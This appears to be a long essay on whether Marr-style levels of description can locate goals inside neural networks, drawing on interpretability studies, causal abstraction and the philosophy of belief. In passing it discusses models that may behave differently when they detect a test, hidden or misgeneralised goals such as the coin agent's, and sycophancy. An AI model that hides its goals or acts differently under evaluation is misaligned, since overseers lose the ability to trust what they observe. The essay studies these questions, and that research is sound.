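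The coin agent shows that function and goal-relevant structure can differ even with an ordinary history. Its tendency to run right became stronger because running right led to the coin, and only the coin brought reward. On one natural reading of the etiological theory, the tendency is therefore for getting coins, and it malfunctions when the agent runs past one. (Philosophers have a similar dispute about frogs, which snap at any small dark thing that moves. Some say the snapping is for catching flies, and others doubt that history can settle whether it is for flies or for dark specks.) Someone who wanted to repair the agent would need to know that it was supposed to get the coin, but predicting its next move from what its parts are for would give the wrong answer, because the agent runs past the coin to the wall.

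## The view that the existing levels are enough if used more finely

A part can also have a function because of what it now does for the system around it, whatever its history. In a carburettor, the same air valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. McClamrock used this example to argue that Marr's scheme mixes up two ways of changing a description. Once we separate them, we can ask Marr's questions about parts of any size, and features and circuits may not need a level of their own.

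### Grain and context

Dividing a system into smaller or larger parts makes its description finer or coarser. A LISP program may retrieve the first item on a list of students without specifying how the computer stores the list or finds the item. Explaining how requires describing the smaller operations that make up the retrieval.

A description can also include each part's context while keeping the parts the same size. A program in machine language is a list of numbers. Assembly language replaces these numbers, almost one for one, with short words for what each number does at that point in the program. The number 96 might be a command in one place and a quantity to be added in another. The two listings are equally detailed, but only the assembly listing shows this difference.

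Marr's step from the computational level to the algorithmic level makes a description finer and also switches it from numbers to the marks that stand for them. At the computational level, a cash register adds 27 and 15. At the algorithmic level, it combines the digits 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1. Either change can be made without the other. "The register turns the marks 27 and 15 into the marks 42" describes only marks, without dividing the operation into steps. A description can also be finer while still being about numbers, as in "It adds the units, then the tens, then the two results."

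McClamrock found the same mixture in the step from algorithm to implementation, which both explains how the algorithm's basic operations are carried out and replaces symbols with physical mechanisms. He pointed out that an implementation needn't be physical, because another program can carry out a basic operation. Neural networks are an example, since their units are numbers in a program that runs several layers above the chips.

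If Marr's scheme means that a mind has exactly three layers of organisation, it is an empirical claim, and McClamrock thought it was false. Ordinary computers have many nested layers, and he saw no reason to expect fewer in brains. If the scheme is only about context, it leaves out the fact that a procedure is more detailed than the task it performs.

He proposed that investigators find out how many layers each system has. There might be no algorithmic layer, or many. For each layer, they can ask how its parts interact, what the parts contribute to the whole system, and what carries out the operations that the layer treats as basic. These are close to Marr's questions, but investigators can repeat them at every layer.

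McClamrock argued that two kinds of change in two directions give only two neighbouring descriptions, rather than four. An algorithmic description already leaves out context, so there is none to remove before going down. Going up requires grouping small parts, and nobody can tell which ones to group without knowing what they do for the whole. When researchers merge the features for European and US state capitals in an attribution graph, for example, they rely on the role the two features share.

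Induction heads, which help a language model continue repeated patterns, show how the same questions repeat at different grains. At a coarse grain, a single operation finds the last place where the current word appeared and predicts the word that followed it. This is useful because names and phrases recur in text. At a finer grain, the operation has at least two parts. A previous-word head marks each position with the word before it. An induction head then looks for a position marked with the current word and predicts the word at that position.

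The previous-word head's role depends on the circuit that uses it. It supplies the marks that the induction head searches, but another circuit might use the same marks to recognise a two-word phrase. Whether something counts as an algorithm or an implementation also depends on the level one starts from. The pair of heads implements the coarse operation, but it is also an algorithm that matrix multiplications implement. The operations of a chip implement those multiplications.

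### Ever less clever parts

Dennett's scheme allows a similar kind of nesting. *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018) quotes a passage from the 1970s in which he describes how a programmer might design a computer that understands questions in English. The programmer first divides the machine into subsystems that evaluate, remember, discriminate and oversee. Dennett called them "homunculi with a vengeance", meaning little people with their own purposes, information and strategies. The programmer then divides each homunculus into smaller, less clever ones, until each needs only enough intelligence to pick the larger of two numbers. Since a machine can do that, no homunculus remains to be explained.

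There can therefore be intermediate cases between the intentional stance and the design stance, because many subsystems between the whole agent and the simplest mechanism can be a little like agents. The state that steers a line of verse towards "rabbit" would fit into Dennett's army as a member with only one small aim.

Researchers can't tell from the nesting which subsystems to expect, however. Gessell and De Brigard emphasise that, for Dennett, two systems can have the same beliefs and desires but need entirely different functional descriptions. So even if researchers knew a network's goal for certain, they couldn't deduce its circuits from it.

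In *Consciousness* (1987), the philosopher William Lycan complained about "two-levelism", the assumption that the mind has just two levels of explanation, cognitive and neural. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a post on the Brains blog, applies the complaint to Marr. On this reading, Marr's computational level doesn't answer the complaint, because it specifies what a system does and adds no layer of mechanism. A real processor contains arithmetic units and memory registers, which contain logic circuits, which contain logic gates, and one can ask what any of these computes and how.

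Lycan's complaint is a little unfair to Marr. Basileios Kroustallis replied under the post that Marr accepted lower and higher stages in the brain, from neurons to whole areas, and insisted only that a computational explanation was also needed. The complaint works better against people who treat Marr's levels as a complete list of the layers inside a system.

### Where each proposal fits

With grain and context separated, features, circuits, geometry and training history all find some place in the old scheme.

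| Proposal | Grain | Contextual function | Marr's question | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | One direction in one layer | Included only when researchers know what later layers do with the feature | How does the system represent things? (algorithmic) | A larger dictionary may split one feature into several, so the grain isn't fixed |
| Circuits | Anything from two connected components to a whole path from input to output | Included, since each part has a job in producing the output | By what procedure does it work? (algorithmic) | The same circuit implements some coarser operation |
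| Representational geometry | A whole layer, compared across many inputs | Left out, since the distances stay the same whatever later layers read | How does the system represent things? (algorithmic) | It depends on the choice of inputs, and belief geometry also needs a computational theory of what an ideal observer would believe |
| Training history | None, since it doesn't divide the network into parts | Included only as the effect for which training strengthened a part | Why does the system compute this? (computational) | It describes the making of the network, and learning has all three of Marr's levels itself, as Nishihara remarked |

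Features and circuits fit well at Marr's middle level, where features describe the representations and circuits describe the algorithm. Their variation in size is a problem only if one expects a single algorithmic layer. Geometry fits too, as long as it is taken to describe the information later layers could use, which may not be what they do use. Training history is harder to place. It can help explain why a network computes something, but it hardly makes sense to ask how fine-grained it is.

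The table also suggests why the coin agent's goal was hard to find. Bechtel and Shagrir stress that the reason for a computation lies outside the mechanism. The agent tended to run right, which reliably got the coin only while the coin was at the end of the level. A finer description of the weights would have been the same wherever the coin was. Researchers have to consider a network in several environments to describe what it tends towards, however finely they divide it into parts.

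### Who draws the boundaries

People who apply Marr's levels directly to language models still disagree about what belongs at each level. Ku and colleagues choose levels partly by matching methods, taking those for the algorithmic level from psychology and those for the implementational level from neuroscience.

In one psychological method, researchers ask a model how similar pairs of colours or musical notes are, then arrange the items so that similar ones lie close together. GPT-4's answers about colours give something like the colour wheel. GPT-3's answers about notes give a helix, because similarity falls as two notes get further apart but rises again when they are an octave apart. Ku and colleagues treat these shapes as evidence about the algorithmic level, and treat circles that other researchers found in networks' activations as evidence about implementation.

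The division is practical, since outsiders can question a commercial model whose activations they can't see. But the same shape could then belong to either level, depending on whether a researcher found it by questioning the model or by examining its activations. Ku and colleagues recognise that this boundary is less clear in neural networks. They also mention earlier proposals by Allen Newell and John Anderson to separate the algorithm from the cognitive architecture that runs it, which would divide Marr's middle level in two.

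*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* puts both features and circuits in that middle level. It calls the study of what a network represents "semantic interpretation" and the study of the operations on those representations "algorithmic interpretation". It also warns that the choice of smallest part affects what researchers can find. For example, someone who treats attention heads as the smallest parts of a language model will miss any operation that happens entirely in the layers between them.

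Psychologists had a similar argument in 1985. Donald Broadbent held that traditional psychological theories described the algorithm and that the neural networks of James McClelland and David Rumelhart merely implemented it. McClelland and Rumelhart replied that their networks were also at the algorithmic level and competed directly with the traditional theories. McClamrock thought it was pointless to argue over which theories were really at the algorithmic level, since there may be several such levels.

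Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls the scheme a "leaky abstraction" when applied to language models and says each boundary is a choice that someone has to argue for. She still finds the levels useful and recommends a pragmatic approach borrowed from the philosophy of neuroscience. One could, for instance, reserve "implementation" for the chips, which would make almost everything in this debate algorithmic. That would suit an engineer looking for rounding errors, but it would be little help to someone who wants to change a goal, because it puts the weights, features and circuits at the same level.

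Angelou's position is more persuasive than the view that the boundaries between levels have one correct placement. But if the boundaries depend on the purpose, researchers looking for goals can't use Marr's scheme alone to decide how fine-grained their description should be. McClamrock would leave that decision to experiment.

### Information without an algorithm

Some philosophers and psychologists have proposed a level between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels. Peacocke (1986), in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, called his proposal level 1.5. A description at this level states what information a system draws on, but not the algorithm by which it uses that information.

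An earlier example by the philosopher Gareth Evans illustrates the idea. A tiny language has ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make 100 sentences. One speaker has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. Another knows what the 20 words mean and a rule for combining them. The two speakers agree on what every sentence means, so they compute the same function. But they draw on different information, and we can know this without knowing whether the second speaker looks up the name or the predicate first.

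If the speaker who knows the words forgets one name, all ten sentences containing it become unintelligible, whereas the speaker who memorised the sentences could forget any one of the ten and still understand the rest.

Level 1.5 suits the coin agent surprisingly well. Experimenters moved the coin and found that the agent mostly ignored the coin's position. They didn't need to know the agent's algorithm to learn this. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside Claude was the same kind of test, because it showed that Claude used the animal's identity to answer the question about legs.

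Knowing what information an agent uses isn't enough to identify its goal. An agent that seeks coins and an agent that avoids them both use the coins' positions. Telling them apart requires knowing what each agent does with that information, though this may take much less than a full algorithm.

### The best use of limited means

Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, fill the same gap with a series of levels. Marr's computational level concerns the ideal solution to a problem, which real minds often lack the resources to reach. Griffiths and colleagues use what they call resource-rational analysis to find the best solution for a system with limited time and a limited set of basic operations.

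The analysis has four steps. Researchers define the problem and its ideal solution, then assume a set of basic operations and the computing resources each one uses. They work out which algorithm makes the best use of those operations, and compare its predictions with people's behaviour. If the predictions fit poorly, they revise the assumptions. Otherwise, they can analyse one of the basic operations in the same way, a level further down.

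One way to choose the algorithm is to maximise the value of a computation $c$:

$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a) \mid B]\right] - \text{cost}(c).$$

$B$ is what the system believes after the computation, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward from action $a$ in state $s$. The computation is worth doing if the benefit of a better choice of action outweighs the resources it uses. Researchers can also maximise reward per unit of time, which is easier to follow in a numerical example.

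Suppose exactly one of two options will give a reward, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The system can't access these probabilities directly, but it can sample outcomes from them. It draws some number of samples, each taking one unit of time, and chooses the option that gave the reward most often.

| Outcomes imagined | Chance of reward | Rewards per 1,000 units if acting takes 10 units | Rewards per 1,000 units if acting takes 100 units |
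|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50.0 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 52.7 | 5.74 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 47.2 | 5.96 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 38.2 | 6.07 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 34.8 | 6.06 |

Suppose option A is correct 70% of the time. An ideal reasoner would always choose A and succeed 70% of the time. But if acting is quick, the best policy is to imagine one outcome, which amounts to drawing a single sample, and act on it. This means choosing A only 70% of the time. People often choose in roughly these proportions, which is called probability matching and looks irrational at the computational level. Griffiths and colleagues report an analysis by Vul and others in which the best number of samples was close to one for a wide range of realistic time demands.

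Imagining even one outcome with exactly the right probability can be difficult. At the next level down, the system starts with a guess and tries small adjustments, accepting or rejecting each one. If the adjustments take time, it is better to stop early, but the answer then stays too close to the first guess. People show the same bias, which psychologists call anchoring.

The explanation of superposition has the same form. When features rarely occur together, representing them as overlapping directions is the best use of a layer's few units. This explains part of a network's internal structure by its task and its limited size, without describing any particular circuit.

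Resource-rational analysis is much less helpful for finding an unknown goal, because its first step is to state the problem the system solves. Someone could claim that the coin agent wants the coin but that looking for it takes too much effort. If the assumed effort is high enough, this fits the agent's behaviour as well as the claim that it wants to reach the wall. Griffiths and colleagues remark that Anderson's earlier version of the method had no rule for when to stop revising. An observer would need independent evidence of how much effort the search takes, perhaps from levels where the coin is hard to miss and only a step away.

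### New levels or refinements

Griffiths and colleagues speak both of levels between Marr's and of refining his scheme. Which wording fits better depends partly on what a level is. In *Leveling the Field*, Kersten, West and Brook compare accounts that use levels as ways of investigating a system with accounts that treat them as layers in the world. They put Marr at the first extreme and Newell at the other. For Newell, each layer consists of components from the layer below, and larger components take longer to operate, so differences in timing reveal the layers.

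If levels are ways of investigating a system, the proposals by Peacocke and by Griffiths and colleagues refine the existing levels. Both start with Marr's question about what a system computes and go part of the way towards his question about how it does so. Neither identifies a new size of component. Their questions can be asked at different scales, such as what information a single attention head draws on, or how a whole model makes the best use of limited memory.

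Newell's timing test works badly on artificial networks, so his approach supports new levels less than it might seem to. A circuit that spans ten layers takes longer to operate than one that spans two, but a single feature is ready at the same moment as the rest of its layer. The test would therefore separate some circuits from others without separating features from geometry.

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, whom Kersten and colleagues quote, had a more useful criterion. If one vocabulary can express a regularity that another can't, that is a first reason to recognise an independent level. By this standard, circuits have a reasonable claim to be a level if the same ones recur in networks with different weights. McClamrock could accept that, since his scheme allows any number of layers. The only disagreement left would be whether Marr's list was a list of layers. Kelly's proposed middle-level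 theory, which he puts at Marr's algorithmic level, would raise no further difficulty.

### Two hierarchies that may not meet

This view assumes that researchers who divide an agent into simpler subsystems will eventually reach the same parts as researchers who start with units and group them into larger ones. Gessell and De Brigard doubt that this will happen in brains.

Gessell and De Brigard start from a change in Dennett's view. In 2017, he wrote that he had been wrong to think of neurons as obedient clerks. He now placed the simple, machine-like parts inside neurons, among their proteins, and described neurons themselves as "more enterprising". Gessell and De Brigard add evidence that neurons do much more than switch on and off. They can release chemicals that affect whole circuits, for example, and they seem to carry signals from more than one stimulus at a time. Dennett suggested that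 neurons have something like wants. They have to maintain themselves and obtain energy, and they seek connections that help them predict their inputs.

If so, aims gradually drop out of the description at levels below the person, then reappear at the level of the neuron. But the neural descriptions may not fit the psychological ones. Suppose a small network of neurons is best described as predicting some property P. A psychologist who divides memory into a part that stores and a part that retrieves may have no use for P. An experiment designed to find the part that retrieves would then measure activity in neurons whose work is divided differently. Gessell and De Brigard claim only that such a mismatch is possible, but they think it would threaten the usual goal of cognitive neuroscience, which is to match mental processes with neural structures.

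Artificial units have no energy to obtain or damage to repair, so they don't have wants of this kind, but the objection doesn't depend on such wants. Training keeps whatever reduces the error, even if no person would have divided the task that way. The unit that responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs has no obvious place in a sensible plan for recognising images.

The best reply comes from McClamrock's claim that nobody can group parts upwards without knowing what they do for the whole. Researchers who accept this claim check each group of parts against the system's behaviour as they go, instead of building one hierarchy from below and hoping that it meets another from above. If the parts don't match the proposed subsystems, the researchers can change the subsystems. For instance, it is puzzling that a single unit responds to both cats' faces and cars, but the puzzle goes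 away once researchers describe directions instead of units.

Using the existing levels more finely requires methods that can find things researchers did not expect. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* reported in 2024 that every circuit identified so far in a real language model had required researchers to specify the whole algorithm beforehand. Such a search can confirm or reject the specified algorithm but is unlikely to suggest a different one. Attribution graphs improve on this because they start with features that nobody chose in advance.

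The hierarchies may still not meet everywhere. Swaps such as spider for ant usually worked in the larger Claude models, but not always, so even a simple plan (identify the animal, then count its legs) may match the inside of a network only some of the time. A search for goals can succeed without a complete match. A plan for the coin agent made from above might include a part that stores the target, while a study from below might find only circuits for running right and dodging obstacles. Researchers could then remove the target store from the plan and still predict that the agent will run past the coin.

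## The view that goals should be read from behaviour first

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) wants researchers searching for a network's goals to find its propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it will rain today. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or supposing it for the sake of argument.

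Chalmers argues that a list of active concepts can't show what a system's goals are. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even knowing the whole proposition isn't enough, since a system can believe that a war has started without having war as a goal.

### A log of thoughts

Chalmers proposes a tool for "thought logging", which would take a network's computational states and list its attitudes as they change. In his simplest example, the log of a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete log could be infinite, because anyone who believes one thing is disposed to believe endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers would therefore log only the active attitudes,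 or the most important ones. A fuller version would also record which attitudes led to which, and the mechanism behind each.

He doesn't require the system to have a mind. In his broad sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70. The log would be an agent-level description, but researchers would derive it from the network's insides, using features and circuits as evidence for its entries.

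No current method can produce such a log. In causal tracing, researchers disrupt a model's processing of "the Eiffel Tower" until it stops answering "Paris", then restore the original activations piece by piece to see which ones bring the answer back. They can then edit the part they find so that the model places the tower in Rome and advises tourists to fly there. But the edited model still doesn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked about towers in Rome. The method also handles only one fact at a time, and researchers must choose each fact beforehand.

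Probes are small separate models that learn to predict a property from a network's activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes the best-known example, a language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes predicted from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The probes themselves might have computed the board from the moves, so the experimenters also edited the activations to match a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board, which shows that the model was using its representation of the board.

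To train these probes, experimenters had to know the true state of the board. Chalmers points out that such knowledge is much harder to get outside games, and that it isn't obvious how to train a probe for goals. Sparse autoencoders can be trained without such knowledge, but they mostly find concepts. One feature in Claude is active when the model is being sycophantic. This doesn't show that the model has the goal of flattering anyone, because a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. A model's written reasoning may state a goal outright, but it is often wrong about why the model gave its answer, and it leaves a lot out.

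### Matching states to a job description

To decide whether an internal state that affects what a model does is a belief, a desire or an intention, researchers usually list what each of these is supposed to do and check whether the state does it. Friedman and Duede (2026) call this the Common-Sense Methodology in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*.

For belief, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give four requirements, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

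| Requirement | What it demands of the representation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about things the model should know |
| Coherence | It treats a sentence and its negation as opposites, and gives the same verdict when someone rephrases the sentence |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers |
| Use | The model relies on it in deciding what to write |

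Accuracy alone isn't enough, because other properties correlate with truth in any practical set of test sentences. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. The probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the sentences included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence is easier to test, since we can know that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd without knowing which. But tracking "true and easy to verify" may be about as coherent as tracking "true".

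By a common criterion, a system wants something if it tends to act in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. Intentions require more. Iwan Williams, in *Intention-like representations in language models?*, tests two kinds of internal state against five properties of intentions. According to Friedman and Duede's summary, an intention functions to make the world match its content, can concern the distant future, can be abstract enough to be satisfied in several ways, involves commitment and so resists reconsideration, and has a place in a larger plan.

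One of his candidates is the function vector. If a prompt reads "hot, cold; tall, short; wet", a language model may continue with "dry", although nobody has told it to give opposites. Researchers identify the set $H$ of attention heads that contribute most to success at such a task, average each head's output over many examples, and add up the averages:

$$v = \sum_{h \in H} \bar{a}_h.$$

Adding a function vector $v$ to the activations while the model reads a single word can make it produce the opposite of that word. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that these vectors also trigger their tasks in ordinary text that doesn't resemble the original examples.

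That makes a function vector somewhat like an abstract instruction to oneself. Williams's other candidate is the kind of feature that steers a line of verse towards its rhyme. He concludes that both resemble intentions in several respects but differ from human intentions. In particular, a rhyme the model hasn't chosen can still influence the line, which looks like a lack of commitment.

Function vectors also do badly on something like Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that the vector extracted for a concept from open-ended questions was nearly perpendicular to the one extracted from multiple-choice questions. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a vector can work in many settings even if researchers would extract a different one in some of them. But it means that a state can cause the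 right behaviour without being the model's general representation of the task. Opiełka and colleagues also identified other vectors, likewise built from attention head outputs, that were more stable across formats.

### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede think this approach risks working at the "wrong level of analysis". Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while privately doubting it. In court, her acceptance guides what she says, fits with her other claims and covers every subject that comes up, so it does much of what a belief is supposed to do.

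A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across situations, whereas an acceptance depends on the practical stakes. For example, a lawyer who accepts in court that her client is innocent might refuse to bet her own savings on it. A probe trained on sentences labelled true or false can't detect this difference, because the labels don't record it. Friedman and Duede add that researchers would struggle even to design a suitable set of examples.

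They make a similar objection to the verdict on intentions. Someone committed to catching a train may still choose a route past the bus stop, in case the train doesn't come. The bus affects their route, but they are no less committed to the train. The unchosen rhyme might be a fallback of this kind, and an experimenter can't rule this out by looking at the two rhymes in isolation.

Behaviour across varied contexts should therefore come first. This argument is modelled on *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), in which John Krakauer and colleagues criticised neuroscientists for studying circuits without paying enough attention to what animals do. According to Friedman and Duede, Krakauer and colleagues doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather.

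Their more detailed example is about fish that sense objects in the dark with a weak electric field. When two of these fish meet, they change their fields to avoid interfering with each other. Scientists mapped this response with signals that covered the whole fish. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that such signals are mainly communication, while prey produce signals over a small area. When they applied signals to a small area, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed.

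Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as a language model's environment. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. In one study they cite, Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics, then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. Both the models' stated views and their choices shifted after they had debated or read about such questions, a finding that doesn't depend on whether the models have beliefs.

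The tests should also be severe, meaning that a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. If models with a certain goal pass a test 95% of the time and models without it pass 5% of the time, one pass multiplies the odds that a model has the goal by 19. A test that both kinds pass equally often would leave the odds unchanged, as the coin agent's training levels did.

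### What behaviour leaves open

Friedman and Duede are right that internal evidence needs behavioural evidence to interpret it. Herrmann and Levinstein's account reflects this, since a representation that never affects the model's output fails their requirement of use. Interventions also depend on behaviour, because their results are changes in what the model does.

But the example of the electric fish is a reason to study behaviour first, not to study only behaviour, because watching the fish hunt led scientists to a mechanism. Friedman and Duede accept that work on mechanisms can produce important results, though they don't expect it to contribute the most.

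The case for doing without an intermediate description is much weaker. A believer and an accepter can behave identically in every setting tried so far, just as a probe can give the same reading for both. A severe test separates them only if someone thinks of a setting in which they would act differently. Friedman and Duede admit that a result in one context may not hold in another, and they see the resulting caution as an advantage. But for someone looking for a hidden goal, the untested contexts are the main worry.

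They also acknowledge that a model may change its behaviour when it detects a test. Varying the context helps only if the model fails to recognise some of the variations as tests. The workspace experiments on Claude show how internal evidence can help, since researchers could use words such as "fictional" in the lens output to identify specific directions to remove.

There is a further difficulty, which is that behaviour reflects beliefs and desires together. Economists have a neat way to measure a person's confidence that something is true. They ask for a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and pay $1 - (1-x)^2$ dollars if the thing is true and $1 - x^2$ dollars if it is false. Someone whose real confidence is $p$ can expect to receive

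$$1 - p(1-x)^2 - (1-p)x^2,$$

which is largest when $x = p$. A person who is 70% confident can expect 79 cents for answering 0.7, but only 70 cents for claiming certainty.

This works because the experimenter can assume that the person wants more money. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive the payment, and might not care about it if it could. Without a known desire, the same answer fits many beliefs. Inferring a desire without a known belief is just as hard. If an AI assistant deletes a user's only copy of a file, it may have wanted to destroy the work or may have mistaken the file for a duplicate. An experimenter could tell the assistant that no other copy exists and see whether it still deletes the file, but this assumes that the assistant believes what it is told. Reading or editing its representation of the file, as the Othello experimenters did with the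 board, would give independent evidence about the belief.

### The case for looking inside

In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein argued for looking inside language models because the models gave researchers little behaviour to study. They wrote that language models only produce text and don't plan over long periods, whereas researchers can see and change every activation and restart a model with no memory of the previous trial. The first half of this argument is now outdated. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide a large task into parts, write and test programs, and revise their plans when something fails. They still consider behavioural evidence more limited for language models than for people, partly because an agent's apparent goal usually comes from the user's instructions.

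Grzankowski (2024) argues in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* that more behavioural evidence doesn't remove the need to know how a system produces its behaviour. We trust a reasoning test for children partly because we know that their brains resemble those of adults. We have no similar background knowledge to justify using the same test on a language model. Grzankowski compares the risk of relying on behaviour alone to the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to cues from the people watching.

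The case of Clever Hans supports Grzankowski's claim that success on a test can mislead, but it supports Friedman and Duede's remedy at least as well. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed the horse's method without looking inside the horse, by changing whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see him. However, Pfungst had an advantage that people studying a language model often lack, because the answer could have reached the horse in only a few ways.

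Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but they call the evidence about stable dispositions to act inconclusive. They don't claim that internal access has settled whether the models have goals. Their main worry is that a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. They suggest two explanations. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own goal, such as writing a poem or winning at chess. Or every conversation might serve one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, even when that requires the model to say things it doesn't believe.

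Either explanation would fit much of the same behaviour. If there is one lasting goal, researchers might find a single internal state whose removal changes the model's conduct in both the poetry and the chess. Failing to find one would prove little, since even a simple concept can have nearly perpendicular function vectors in two question formats. If they did find one, they would still need behavioural tests to learn whether the goal was to please the user or only to follow instructions. For instance, they could give the model a user who would be happier if it disobeyed.

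## Whether a network has one correct intermediate description

Researchers look inside a network partly because its behaviour can fit several goals equally well. If its internals also fit several incompatible descriptions equally well, an intermediate level of description looks more like the describer's choice than a fact about the network.

This would be a bigger problem for some positions than for others. Olah and colleagues claimed that features are the basic units of a network, so a second, conflicting list of units would count against their claim. Angelou, who thinks the boundaries between levels depend on the researcher's purpose, should expect such conflicts. Friedman and Duede could treat them as another reason to start with behaviour. To find out how serious the problem is, researchers need a precise test of whether a description fits, and many use causal abstraction for this.

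### Swapping an intermediate value

Causal abstraction compares a network with a simpler, high-level model of what it computes. One can intervene on the network and then translate the result into the terms of the high-level model. Or one can translate the intervention first and carry it out in the high-level model. The high-level model is faithful if both routes always give the same result. In notation adapted from *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), this is

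$$\tau(\text{Solve}(L^{I})) = \text{Solve}(H^{\omega(I)}).$$

$L$ is the network, $H$ is the high-level model, and $I$ is an intervention on the network. The map $\tau$ translates the network's activations into the variables of $H$, and $\omega$ translates the intervention. "Solve" means working out the value of every variable after the intervention.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. It might first compute $a+b$ and then add $c$, or first compute $b+c$ and then add $a$. Both hypotheses predict the right total for every input, so we can't distinguish them from the network's behaviour.

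To test these hypotheses, an experimenter runs the network on a base input, $(1,2,3)$, and a source input, $(4,5,9)$. The experimenter then repeats the base run, but replaces the supposed intermediate value with the one from the source run. Under the first hypothesis, $a+b$ changes from 3 to 9, and the output should be $9+3=12$. Under the second, $b+c$ changes from 5 to 14, and the output should be $1+14=15$.

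The translation $\tau$ can be very simple. If a unit always outputs ten times $a+b$, then $\tau$ divides that output by ten, so when the experimenter changes the output from 30 to 90, this corresponds to changing $a+b$ from 3 to 9.

The choice of source input matters:

| What the replaced part holds | Output with source (4,5,6) | Output with source (4,5,9) | Output with source (2,4,7) |
|---|---|---|---|
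| $a+b$ | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| $b+c$ | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| $c$ alone | 9 | 12 | 10 |

The source $(4,5,6)$ can't separate the two hypotheses. The source $(4,5,9)$ can, but it doesn't rule out a third hypothesis, that the replaced part holds only $c$. The source $(2,4,7)$ separates all three. In practice, researchers use many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the network's output matches the prediction.

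However, some networks satisfy both hypotheses. One example has three hidden units that copy $a$, $b$ and $c$, and an output unit that adds them. Replacing the first two units with their values from $(4,5,9)$ gives 12, and replacing the last two gives 15, as the hypotheses predict. The predictions also hold for every other pair of inputs, so both hypotheses are faithful by the definition, although the network never computes either partial sum. The conflict is mild here because the three copies explain why both descriptions work.

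### Eighty-five circuits for one small task

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the descriptions that pass tests like these. Counting them all is possible only in tiny networks. The paper's main example has two hidden layers of three units and computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in different ways that use different intermediate values. One procedure checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

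In one search, Méloux and colleagues tried every way of removing units and connections from a very small network, and found 85 sub-networks, or circuits, that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logical operations that matched the activations of each unit in a circuit. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of the same network.

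In the other search, they started with an algorithm and looked for groups of units where replacing the activations had exactly the predicted effects. They tried only two algorithms on this network. Both fitted, and there were 159 perfect ways of matching them to its units.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

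These numbers partly reflect how easy the task is. Apart from noise that the researchers added, XOR has only four inputs, so an intermediate value of 0 or 1 can follow only 16 patterns across them, and many labels are bound to fit. Networks that had to compute several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, though the number no longer clearly fell after four operations. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but they reasonably ask anyone who believes this to show why.

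*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Sometimes more than one subset was sufficient for an answer. This was common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high, so the XOR figures probably shouldn't be extrapolated directly to larger models.

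### When the translation does the computing

The translation in the addition example only divides by ten. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, however complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. Their assumptions are fairly weak. The possible inputs must be countable, no layer may lose information about the input, and setting any one layer's activations must be enough to produce any output. It must also be possible to lay out the algorithm's steps in order along the network's layers.

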